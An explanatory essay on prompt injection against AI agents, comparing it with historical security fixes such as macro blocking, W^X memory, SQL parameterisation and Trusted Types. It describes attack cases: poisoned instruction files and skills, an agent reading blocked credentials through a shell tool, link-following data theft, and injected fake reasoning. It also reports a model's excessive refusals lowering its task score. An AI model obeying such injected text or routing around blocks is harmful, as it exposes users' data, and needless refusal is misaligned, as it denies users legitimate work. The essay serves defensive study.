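A structural fix for ClickFix is hard to design because people have legitimate reasons to paste commands, and programmers do it all day. Apple has tried using the source of the text. According to Apple's *Terminal and script protections*, macOS 26.4 and later warn users who paste text into Terminal from a browser, mail program or messaging app, whatever the text contains. To avoid bothering programmers, the warning appears only if the user has not opened Terminal for more than 30 days and has no common programming tools installed. The user can still choose to paste the text. The system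 also blocks pasted commands that contact a known malicious site or behave like known malware, but an attacker can change both the site and the behaviour.

### Text that an agent loads as instructions

For a language agent, ordinary prose can act like a macro. A coding agent started in a project folder usually looks for a file such as AGENTS.md, which contains directions for working on the project, like how to run its tests. If the user downloaded the project from a stranger, the stranger wrote those directions. Plug-ins and outside tools create a similar problem, because the model reads each one's description to learn when and how to use it. A dishonest developer can add an instruction to that description, for example to include the contents of a private file with every request.

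Agents can also load instructions from skills, which are packages of written directions for a type of task and may include programs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in the style of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can install skills from online marketplaces. At the time of the study, these marketplaces offered more than a million skills. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones.

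Pirch and colleagues also describe how a skill's text reaches the model. When a message arrives, the harness combines the agent's standing instructions, its stored memories, and the descriptions of its tools and skills into the system prompt, which contains the model's instructions for how to behave. The harness then adds the user's request, followed by the result of each tool call. In all four agents they tested, trusted and untrusted text ended up together in the model's context, which is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. The standing instructions may include a warning about prompt injection, but the model has to apply it, and later text can lead the model to disregard it.

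Some developers leave the decision to the user. The code editor Visual Studio Code keeps an unfamiliar folder in a restricted mode until the user chooses to trust it, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code shows a similar prompt. This is better than loading everything silently, but it closely resembles the "Enable Content" button. The user wants to start working and can rarely tell from the prompt whether one of several hundred files is malicious.

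A sandbox limits the damage by restricting which files and network connections a program can use. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that OpenClaw can run tool calls in a sandbox, but the user has to turn it on. Office had the same weakness before 2022. Companies could set a policy to block macros from the internet, but users were unprotected if nobody had set it.

Even a restriction that is on by default can fail if it covers only some of the agent's tools. By default, Google's coding agent Antigravity blocked its file-reading tools from opening files that a project had listed as excluded from its shared code. Such files often contain passwords. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection by Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes how the security company PromptArmor tested this restriction in 2025. A web page posing as a programming guide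 contained instructions for the agent to collect the project's credentials. When the file-reading tools were blocked, the model used a general command-line tool to print the file.

A harness could copy Office more closely by loading instruction files only if the user wrote them or an approved publisher signed them. This would protect against harmful programs inside a skill much as it does against macros, since a program that never runs does no harm. It would protect less against harmful instructions in text. When Office blocks a macro, the user can still read the document safely, because Office keeps the program separate from the words. An agent that doesn't automatically load a project's instruction file may still have to read the project's other files to do its job, and those can contain the same instructions.

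### Restricting the agent after it reads untrusted content

If the harness cannot keep hostile instructions away from the model, it can limit what the model can do after reading them. In the simplest version, the harness keeps one flag for each session. The flag starts as "clean" and changes to "exposed" when a tool returns untrusted content. From then on, the harness refuses certain tool calls, such as sending mail to new addresses. The model cannot reset the flag, so the check is deterministic. It is also blunt, because a single harmless web page triggers the same restrictions as a malicious one. A finer system could label each piece of data instead of the whole session.

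*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is a widely cited guide to which capabilities are dangerous together. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. For example, an email assistant might receive a message claiming that its user wants all password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. The assistant has all three capabilities, since it reads the untrusted message, has access to the private mailbox and can send mail. An agent that loads images from the web can also leak data, because it can put stolen data in an image's web address, and the attacker can read it in the web server's records.

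Willison advises removing at least one of the three capabilities. He warns that users can combine all three by accident when they connect tools from different developers, even if each tool is safe alone. A single tool can also provide all three, and he says a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub did.

### The Rule of Two applied to an email assistant

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule and extends it beyond theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

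- it processes untrusted content;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. It needs supervision, for example a person who approves its actions.

Meta's worked example is an assistant called Email-Bot, which a spam message instructs to collect the contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker. Removing any one of the properties stops this attack, but each choice has a cost and leaves the attacker something to try:

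| Property removed | What Email-Bot can still do | What an attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Read mail from trusted senders, search the inbox and send messages | Take over a trusted sender's account, or get that person to forward hostile text |
| Private data | Read any new message and send replies, without access to the real inbox | Make it send spam or false messages |
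| Free communication | Read everything, but send only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft | Distort its summaries, or get the user to approve a harmful draft |

The first option is hard to apply because an inbox is both private and untrusted. It already contains years of messages from strangers, so the harness would have to filter new mail and also hide those old messages when the assistant searches. The second is safe but hardly useful for managing someone's mail, and Meta suggests it for a test environment. The third works well for a user who mostly writes to the same colleagues, but a user who deals with new customers every day would have to check a large share of the drafts.

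Meta allows an agent to change configuration within a session if the change cannot complete an attacker's path from untrusted content through private data to the outside. An agent might research a company on the open web with no access to private files, then lose its ability to communicate externally before gaining access to the inbox. It could still use its research to prepare a report for the user, but an instruction from the web could no longer make it send the inbox's contents anywhere.

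### Objections to the two rules

The trifecta covers only data theft. An injected instruction to delete the inbox needs no outside communication, and Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised Meta's rule for covering such actions. In a later Hacker News comment on that post, writing as simonw, he objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted content and the ability to change things as safe. An agent without access to private data can still do harm, for instance by submitting false information through a web form. He conceded that adding an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta warns that the rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers.

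Developers can also misjudge whether they have removed a property. Anthropic's Claude assistant has a tool for fetching web pages. To prevent data theft, the harness let the tool visit only addresses the user had typed or a search had returned, so an injected instruction to add the user's secrets to an attacker's address would fail. But as Willison recounts, the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a message telling the assistant to spell out the user's name by following them. He could then read the user's name, home city and employer in the site's records. Anthropic closed the gap in 2026 by no longer letting the tool follow those links. As with the spreadsheet inside an ISO file, the rule was sound, but its designers had overlooked a way around it.

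Memory creates another gap. Meta's rule applies to a session, and a new session is supposed to start with a fresh context, but the agents that Pirch and colleagues describe load stored memories into every new prompt. If an agent saves a note while reading a hostile email, the note can carry the attacker's instruction into a session that the harness treats as clean. To prevent this, the harness would have to record which memories came from exposed sessions or block those sessions from saving any.

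Another objection is that the restrictions sacrifice too much usefulness. Meta accepts that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as an agent working in the background with nobody to approve its actions. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to ordinary ChatGPT users in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry stolen data out, but it is optional. OpenAI's head of security said it was for people at higher risk, not for everyone, because it makes the product less useful. Willison approves of the design but infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

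Better models and monitoring may also make such strict rules unnecessary. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans. Auto mode screens an agent's commands instead of asking the user about each one. Anthropic had commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models.

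This is a much better result than earlier defences achieved under determined attack. Willison describes a 2025 study in which researchers tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences. Attack success rates for most of these defences were originally reported as near zero, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Willison quotes a description of Anthropic's test that does not mention attackers revising their attempts against auto mode, so the 720 failed attempts may not predict how well auto mode would hold up against attackers who adapt.

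Willison also doubts that any screening could catch a malicious software package whose documentation tells the agent to download model files before running the tests. The command looks like routine setup, but the program it downloads steals whatever data it can reach. A harness that cut off network access after the agent read the documentation would stop the theft, but it would also block downloads of packages the project needs.

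## Memory that cannot run as code, and models that cannot separate instructions from data

Office stores a macro separately from the document's text, but an ordinary computer keeps a running program's instructions and data as numbers in the same memory. For decades, many processors would run any of those numbers as instructions. Prompt injection has a similar cause, since a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Engineers fixed much of the memory problem in hardware, but researchers disagree about whether a language model could have an equivalent fix.

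### How a buffer overflow takes over a program

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program reserves for incoming data. Suppose a mail server reserves 64 bytes for a sender's name and copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. Near the buffer, the memory also holds a return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current piece of code finishes. The classic attack has three steps:

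1. The attacker sends a "name" much longer than 64 bytes, containing machine code and a new return address.
2. The server copies it all into memory. The excess runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites the real return address.
3. When the current piece of code finishes, the processor follows the attacker's address back to the machine code and runs it with the mail server's authority.

In 1988 the Morris worm used an overflow of this kind, among other methods, to spread across the early internet.

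### Writable or executable, never both

Operating systems divide memory into pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, and keep a table of what programs may do with each one. Under a policy called W^X ("write xor execute"), a page may be writable or executable, but not both. The mail server's code is therefore in pages that nobody can overwrite, and the buffer is in a page whose contents the processor will not run.

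The first two steps of the attack still work. At the third, the processor checks the page's permission, does not run the machine code, and alerts the operating system, which normally shuts the program down. The attacker has crashed the mail server but does not control it. This meets the test for a structural fix against injected code, because the processor blocks the code using a table that the incoming data cannot alter, even though the programmer forgot to check the length.

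OpenBSD, a free, security-focused operating system, introduced W^X in May 2003. Many PC processors at the time could not mark individual pages of memory as non-executable, but AMD added a "no-execute" bit to its new 64-bit processors that year. Microsoft followed in August 2004 with Data Execution Prevention (DEP), part of a major update to Windows XP. By default, DEP protected only the core Windows programs and services, because some older applications generated code in memory as they ran and would have crashed.

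Web browsers still generate code this way to run JavaScript quickly. They can comply with W^X by writing the code to a page and then asking the operating system to make that page executable but not writable. In 2016 OpenBSD began refusing pages that were both writable and executable, unless the administrator had allowed an exception for the program.

### Attacks that reuse existing code

W^X does not prevent the overflow, so the attacker can still choose the return address. The processor will not run code the attacker has injected, but the address can point to code already in memory. An early version of this attack jumped to a standard library function that starts other programs.

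In 2007 the computer scientist Hovav Shacham showed that attackers could do much more with a technique called return-oriented programming. The attacker searches the program and its libraries for short snippets that each do one small thing, such as loading a number, and end with a return instruction. That instruction makes the processor fetch the next return address from memory. The attacker fills the overflowing buffer with a list of snippet addresses, and the processor runs the snippets in order. With enough snippets, the attacker can carry out any computation without adding new instructions. A short chain can also ask the operating system to make the page holding the attacker's own code executable, which switches off the protection for that page.

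In response, operating systems began loading code at random addresses, so that attackers would not know where the snippets were. Attackers then looked for a second flaw that revealed the addresses. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, count about three decades from the discovery of buffer overflows to a mature set of defences, each of which blocked some methods of attack and made the rest harder.

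### Languages that remove the error

A memory-safe language such as Rust, Java or Go prevents the overflow itself. If a program tries to write a 65th byte into a 64-byte buffer, the language's built-in checks stop it. The return address stays intact, so the attacker cannot begin either kind of attack.

Google's Android team reports that memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. Google wrote more of what was new in Rust and other memory-safe languages and kept most of the old C and C++ code, whose flaws its engineers gradually found and fixed.

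In November 2025 the team reported finding one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and catching it before release. That is roughly 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. Researchers have had longer to search the older code, but that could hardly explain a difference of several thousand times. The flaw was in code marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers do things that its checks cannot verify.

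### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The harness joins everything the model will read into one sequence of tokens. The model's first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. It uses the same table for the whole sequence, so the word "delete" gets the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email. Later layers mix information from different positions, and the last one calculates how likely each possible next token is, whether the model is writing a reply or a tool call.

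Nothing in this process checks a token's permission before it affects the output. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes for Britain's NCSC that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'".

Developers do label the parts of the sequence, using reserved tokens called role markers to show where a system message, a user's message or a tool result begins and ends. An attacker might type a marker into an email, but *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a well-written software library prevents text inside a message from becoming a real marker. The label can therefore be as hard to forge as the permission on a memory page. But a processor will not run a non-executable page, whereas a model has only learned from examples to treat text with different labels differently.

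Attackers can try to undo that learning with text that merely looks authoritative. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious search result written to resemble the model's own reasoning. The result cited a made-up policy and concluded that the model should run a command that would send out the user's simulated private data. The model referred to this passage as its own earlier reasoning and ran the command.

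A strict copy of the no-execute bit would also stop agents from doing useful work. A mail server never needs to run the sender's name as code, but an agent often needs to act on what it reads. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the user asks an agent to check the rating of shoes bought that day and buy a different pair if the rating is below 4.0. The agent finds a rating of 3.2 and buys another pair. The rating has to affect what the agent does even though it comes from untrusted content, but an instruction on the same page to send the user's address to a stranger should not. Both are text with the same label, so the model has to tell them apart by their meaning.

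### Teaching a model to respect the labels

Several training methods try to make models separate instructions from data reliably. Instruction-hierarchy training, which OpenAI uses, ranks text by source, with system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results. The training presents the model with conflicts between these levels and rewards it for following the higher one.

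StruQ, a method that Chen and other researchers published in 2024, reserves a separate message type for untrusted data. The researchers add simulated injections to that data and train the model to answer only the request outside it. SecAlign goes further by pairing each example with two answers, one that carries out the user's request and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Meta-SecAlign, a later version with openly available weights, allowed only 2% of attacks to succeed on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat.

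That benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, however. A real attacker can see that a message has failed and write a better one.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference this makes. It reports the attacks Willison described, which were against 12 published defences. Some of the defences target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a batch of attacks, tried them against the defence, scored the results and used the best ones to produce the next batch. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

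These are some of the results for prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The harness repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training on simulated injections | 96% |
| PromptGuard | A separate model looks for injections | Above 90% |
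| PIGuard | A separate model looks for injections | 71% |
| MELON | A second run, without the user's request, checks whether the agent makes the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two. StruQ failed in every case tested. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's goal as a credential check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request, as Prompt Sandwiching does, doesn't stop this attack because the model treats the credential check as part of carrying out the request.

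Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a great deal of computing power and, when attacking detectors, access to the detectors' confidence scores. Their figures therefore show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but are little guide to how often an ordinary one would. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks. On a subset of scenarios where the researchers compared automated and human attacks, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives an automated test may therefore still fail against a creative person.

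The failure of Meta-SecAlign and StruQ had a precedent in image recognition. Training on a fixed set of doctored images did little to protect image classifiers. They gained meaningful protection only from training against attacks that were optimised as training went on.

### Training against stronger attacks

In October 2026 Chen and colleagues reported success with the same approach for prompt injection. They made two changes to Meta-SecAlign's training, the first of which was to use harder examples. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. For each training example, an attacking model tried up to 240 injections against Llama as trained so far, and the researchers then trained Llama on the most effective one.

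The second change was to the mathematics. For each example, Meta-SecAlign's training minimises the quantity

loss = −log σ( β log [ p(good) / r(good) ] − β log [ p(bad) / r(bad) ] )

"Good" is the response that answers the user's request, and "bad" is the one that follows the injected instruction. p(good) and p(bad) are the probabilities the model in training assigns to these responses given the injected text, and r denotes the corresponding probabilities from the original, undefended model. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. Dividing by r keeps the new model close to the original so that it does not lose its other abilities.

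In Meta-SecAlign, the original model is also given the injected text. If it is likely to follow the injection, r(bad) is high. Training then rewards the new model just for being less likely to follow the injection than the original, and the pressure to improve fades too early. SecPO calculates r from the original model's response to the same text without the injection. The new model has to match the behaviour of a model that was never given the injection, and training pushes hardest on the examples where the original was most likely to follow it.

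With both changes, three kinds of adaptive attack succeeded against Llama in 10.5% of test cases on average, compared with 89.6% after Meta-SecAlign's training. The researchers then reused the saved injections to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open-weight model, without searching for new ones against it. They tested it on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, with up to 800 attempts at each. The attacks eventually succeeded in 8.8% of the combinations, compared with 78.8% for a Qwen model with Meta-SecAlign's training. With only 80 combinations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%, but even 17% would be a large improvement. The new model also completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks, about the same as the undefended original. Its training examples contained no agent tasks, so it seems to have learned something more general than a list of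 known attacks.

The attacks that still worked tended to resemble social engineering. In one case, from a separate evaluation, the user asked the agent to repair a programming environment. Text in a project file claimed that the project's tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran a helper program using MD5, an obsolete and insecure method. The agent did both. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks in that evaluation, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would not have noticed the attack.

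OpenAI trains its models against injection on a much larger scale, using GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models while they trained to resist it. GPT-Red earns a reward for a successful injection, and the defending models earn one for resisting and completing the user's task, so they cannot do well by refusing everything. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public injection competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), and it succeeded in more of them than the human competitors had.

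Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors to train each new model, and the models have become much harder to attack. The AgentDojo search succeeded in 86% of combinations against GPT-5.2 and 11.3% against GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.2 ran without its reasoning mode and GPT-5.5 with it. Yet GPT-Red still reliably breaks every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker was not good enough, and a better attacker could raise the 8.8% for SecPO. OpenAI described GPT-5.6, which it trained using GPT-Red, as its most robust model to date, but Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved".

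### Injection rates and repeated attempts

Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model, report how often prompt injections succeed. Several cards give the success rate for both a single attempt and many, which matters because an attacker whose first email fails can usually send another.

| Model | Test | First attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
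| Claude Opus 4.5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the other two from VentureBeat. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, about 38% of attacks would succeed within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rate is close to 38% after 10 attempts but far below 99% after 100. Some scenarios are probably easy to attack and others very hard, so repeated attempts help an attacker a lot at first and less later.

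The rates also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. When Opus 4.6 was operating a computer, Anthropic's safeguards, which work alongside the model, reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. For the later Opus 4.8, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The two tests may have used different attacks, so the results don't show that coding agents got worse after Opus 4.6.

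By July 2026 the rates were much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is excellent, but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% in similar scenarios. Even a much lower rate may be enough for an attacker who can send a message to thousands of agents.

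### The inseparability argument

Pant and colleagues, three independent researchers, argue in a June 2026 paper that training can never fully protect a model against prompt injection. They set out to prove that a model that processes instructions and data together cannot guarantee perfect protection.

Their argument begins with a guessing game. Someone picks a representation, meaning the list of numbers that the model holds for one position in the text. It is equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text, and the player has to guess which. Even the best possible player will be wrong with probability

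error = ½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce each representation with the same probability, and 1 if no representation could come from both. The player's lowest possible error rate is 50% when TV is 0, 5% when it is 0.9, and zero only when it is 1.

Pant and colleagues also observe that untrusted text has to enter the calculation that produces the model's decisions for the model to use it. They add that an attacker can express the same content in an unlimited number of ways, including other languages, odd spellings and meaningless added characters, while training covers only a finite number. They conclude that no defence inside the model can guarantee that its decisions about tools and refusals will depend only on what the untrusted text means, and not on how it is written.

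The formula is a standard result in statistics, but how much it implies about language models depends on whether TV is below 1. For the initial embeddings it clearly is, because the same word gets the same embedding everywhere. In the vocabularies of three models, between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens used in system prompts also appeared in ordinary users' messages. But the model makes its decisions from words in context. By the later layers, each representation can also reflect the role markers and the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume that TV is still below 1 there.

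They justify this by arguing that a model with complete separation could not process users' text in the same space as instructions. But a model could use one number in each list to record whether the text is trusted, and treat the rest of the list the same way in both cases. TV would then be 1, and the model would lose almost nothing.

Their measurements do not settle the question either. They compared 300 system prompts with 300 user messages inside Llama 3.1 8B and found the two groups partly distinct at every layer they checked. But they used a different measure of distance, which can be well below its maximum even when two groups do not overlap. The prompts and messages also contained different texts, so some of the difference may come from the subject matter. A better experiment would put the same sentence in a trusted message and an untrusted one, then test whether the two can still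 be told apart by their representations.

Even if the distributions overlap, saying that a defence has no guarantee is a much weaker claim than saying that it often fails. At a TV of 0.999998, the best guesser would be wrong once in a million tries. The point about finite training applies to anything a machine learns from examples, and it means that good results on the training examples don't prove good behaviour elsewhere. At one step of the proof, Pant and colleagues go from saying that a defence cannot guarantee the right decision on some new wording to saying that it gets that wording wrong. But a defence without a guarantee can still make the right decision, as in their own small experiment. They tried five well-known attack techniques on two models, and both models refused every time, although the wording of their replies changed.

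The property in the theorem requires the model to make the same decision however the attacker phrases a given message, which is also not quite resistance to injection. A model that obeyed every injected instruction in every phrasing would satisfy it. It would also be violated, without any harm, if a model handled a plain email correctly but refused to read the same email in code.

The theorem does not apply to three kinds of design:

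- separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, which exchange information only through a restricted channel;
- models whose internal connections block untrusted text from reaching the parts that make decisions;
- systems in which software outside the model decides whether to allow a tool call.

A harness with a deterministic check does the third. If the theorem holds, it is therefore an argument for relying on such checks.

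Pant and colleagues also exempt ASIDE, a 2025 design that gives each token a different embedding depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. This is probably the closest thing so far to a no-execute bit inside a model, since an attacker cannot change a token's label by choosing different words. But the model's later layers still have to learn how to use the label. Unlike a processor, which cannot run code from a page marked non-executable, the model can still follow an instruction in tokens labeled as data.

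### Accepting the risk or training it down

David C reaches a conclusion similar to Pant and colleagues' without a theorem. Programmers can fix an ordinary program that is a confused deputy, but a language model is, in David C's words, "inherently confusable", and training it to prefer instructions over data only adds a distinction that the technology lacks. Designers should therefore assume that anyone who can get text to the model can use all of its tools. One simple rule is that whenever an agent reads something, its privileges drop to those its operator would give the author of that text. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C thinks it may not be a good use of a language model.

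This is sound advice for anyone designing a harness, but it is less convincing as a prediction about models, because a learned distinction can still be reliable. Processors also treated code and data alike originally, and the no-execute bit had to be added later.

Chen and colleagues argue that their results weaken the common view that nobody can rely on a model for security. They do not think prompt injection is solved, and they recommend combining robust models with detectors and sandboxes, none of which is perfect. They note that sandboxes thought to be secure have also failed. Training is most useful for actions that the harness has to allow, such as replying to a customer, where a deterministic check may be unable to tell a good reply from a harmful one. False information can also influence a model without containing any instructions for it to ignore, which is a separate problem.

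Training also makes attacks more expensive. In the AgentDojo tests, the average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. That increase wouldn't deter a thief after a company's payroll, but the average number of attempts also more than doubled, from 109 to 227. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works. More attempts give an operator who keeps such logs more chances to notice the attack, unless the attacker has rehearsed it on a copy of the same model.

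Developers can also make a model too suspicious. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of ordinary tasks in which the agent has to adjust its plan to what it reads, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0%, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for the much smaller undefended Qwen model. Chen and colleagues found that excessive refusals were a substantial part of the reason for Claude's lower score.

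## Database queries with a fixed structure, and agents with a fixed plan

Training can make a model less likely to follow injected text, but the model still decides whether to follow it. Database programmers had a similar problem with text that turned into commands. They solved it by setting the structure of each command before the text arrived, so the solution did not depend on recognising hostile text. Several designs for language agents likewise set the agent's plan before untrusted text arrives.

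### SQL injection on a login page

Most programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a visitor to a login page types the name alice and the password tulip42, and a carelessly written program pastes both into a query:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'tulip42'
```

The database searches for a user with that name and password, and the program logs the visitor in if there is one. (A well-run site stores a hash of the password instead, but the attack is the same.) An attacker who doesn't know Alice's password types `alice' --` as the name and leaves the password empty. The query becomes:

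```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND password = ''
```

The attacker's quotation mark ends the name, and the two hyphens begin a comment, which the database ignores. The password check is now inside the comment, so the database returns Alice's record and the program logs the attacker in as Alice.

A parameterised query has placeholders where the input will go:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
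```

The program sends this text first, without the visitor's input. The database parses it, which means working out what operation the text describes. Here, the operation is a search for records that satisfy two comparisons. The database puts the visitor's input into the comparisons only after parsing, so it treats the quotation mark and hyphens as ordinary characters. It looks for a user whose name is exactly `alice' --` and finds none.

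Parameterised queries are a structural fix for SQL injection. They give complete protection when a programmer applies them correctly, and a programmer who misses one can restore that protection by correcting the mistake. Willison (2025) argues that defences against prompt injection should meet the same standard. If parameterised queries worked only 99% of the time, he writes, nothing that relies on a database protected this way would be safe.

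Placeholders can stand only for values, and a column name is part of the command. So if visitors can choose which column to sort a table by, the program has to check their choice against a list of permitted columns.

David C writes in a post that SQL injection peaked around 2010, and that websites now rarely have the flaw because a decade of breaches then led to better defaults. The post gives no counts, but better evidence is available for a related attack on web pages.

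### Cross-site scripting

A web page can contain text and scripts, which are small programs that the browser runs. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a page that other people visit, for instance by posting it in a comment. Visitors' browsers run it with the same access as the site's own scripts, so it can read their data or act in their accounts.

web.dev's *Prevent DOM-based cross-site scripting vulnerabilities with Trusted Types* describes two kinds of cross-site scripting. In the first, the server builds the page by pasting pieces of text together, much like the unsafe login program. Programmers can prevent this kind with templates that escape text automatically. The template replaces each "<" in a comment with a code that the browser displays as "<" but doesn't treat as the start of a script. Good templates also adjust the replacement to where the text goes, because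 a link that begins with "javascript:" can run a program without any angle brackets.

The second kind happens in the browser. One of the site's own scripts takes some text, perhaps from the page's address, and passes it to a browser function that interprets text as part of the page. A browser feature called Trusted Types makes these functions reject plain text and accept only objects created by code that the site's engineers have approved. A programmer who forgets to clean some text gets an error instead of a vulnerability, and reviewers only have to check the approved code.

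In 2018, cross-site scripting accounted for more than a third of what Google paid outside researchers for reporting flaws, according to Bjarki, a Google engineer, in *Eliminating XSS by adopting Trusted Types*. Wang, Bangert and Kern (2021), also of Google, acknowledge in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* that inspecting and testing code had not reliably removed these flaws from complex applications. Google therefore replaced the risky browser functions with safe ones across the company and set its tools to reject code that still used the old ones.

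The flaws almost disappeared where programmers could use only the safe method. Security Boulevard's *Google fights DOM XSS with Trusted Types* (2021) reports that more than 130 Google services had adopted Trusted Types since 2019 and that Google had seen no cases of the browser kind in them. Google's *Secure by Design*, which covers both kinds, states that hundreds of applications built on the company's safe framework together averaged less than one report of cross-site scripting a year over three years. Programmers elsewhere can use the same techniques but usually don't have to, and MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues software flaws, ranked cross-site scripting as the industry's top weakness.

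A ranking and a rate cannot be compared directly. Google's applications also have several other protections, and its figure counts only reported flaws, so some may be missing. But Google pays researchers to find flaws, and reports across the whole company fell by more than 90% while it added applications and raised its rewards. So large a fall is hard to explain without the change in the default.

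### Planning before reading

Agents cannot copy the parameterised query exactly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates a command from its values. However, before the agent reads anything untrusted, the harness can fix which tool calls it may make.

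*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) catalogues such designs and gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The model plans two tool calls from the request alone, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. The harness then allows only those two calls. If a stranger's calendar invitation contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the model may try to follow it, but the harness will block the deletion because it is not in the plan.

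In this design, the model still reads the calendar and then writes the email. A stricter version uses two models, so the one that makes the plan never reads untrusted text.

### Two models and one email from Bob

Willison proposed the stricter version in 2023, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. One model, the planner, can request tool calls but reads only trusted text, mainly the user's request. A second model, the reader, processes untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, connects the two models.

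Suppose the user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in his last email." The planner reads that sentence and a list of the available tools, and writes four steps:

1. Fetch the latest email from Bob and store it as EMAIL.
2. Ask the reader which document EMAIL requests, and store the answer as TITLE.
3. Search the user's files for TITLE and store the best match as FILE.
4. Send FILE to Bob's address in the user's address book.

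The controller carries out the steps and stores the contents of the variables without passing them to the planner. After the first step, the planner receives confirmation that EMAIL exists, but not its contents. In the second step, the controller gives the text of the email to the reader and stores the reply, which the planner never receives either. In the fourth step, the controller attaches the file to a message, and the planner still has only the name FILE.

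If Bob's email includes an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the reader may obey, but it can only produce text, which the controller stores as TITLE. The search for a file with that title probably finds nothing. The instruction never reaches the planner, so it cannot add a step. For the choice of steps, the design meets all three parts of the test for a structural fix, provided that the user's request contains only the user's own words, because any text pasted into the request reaches the planner.

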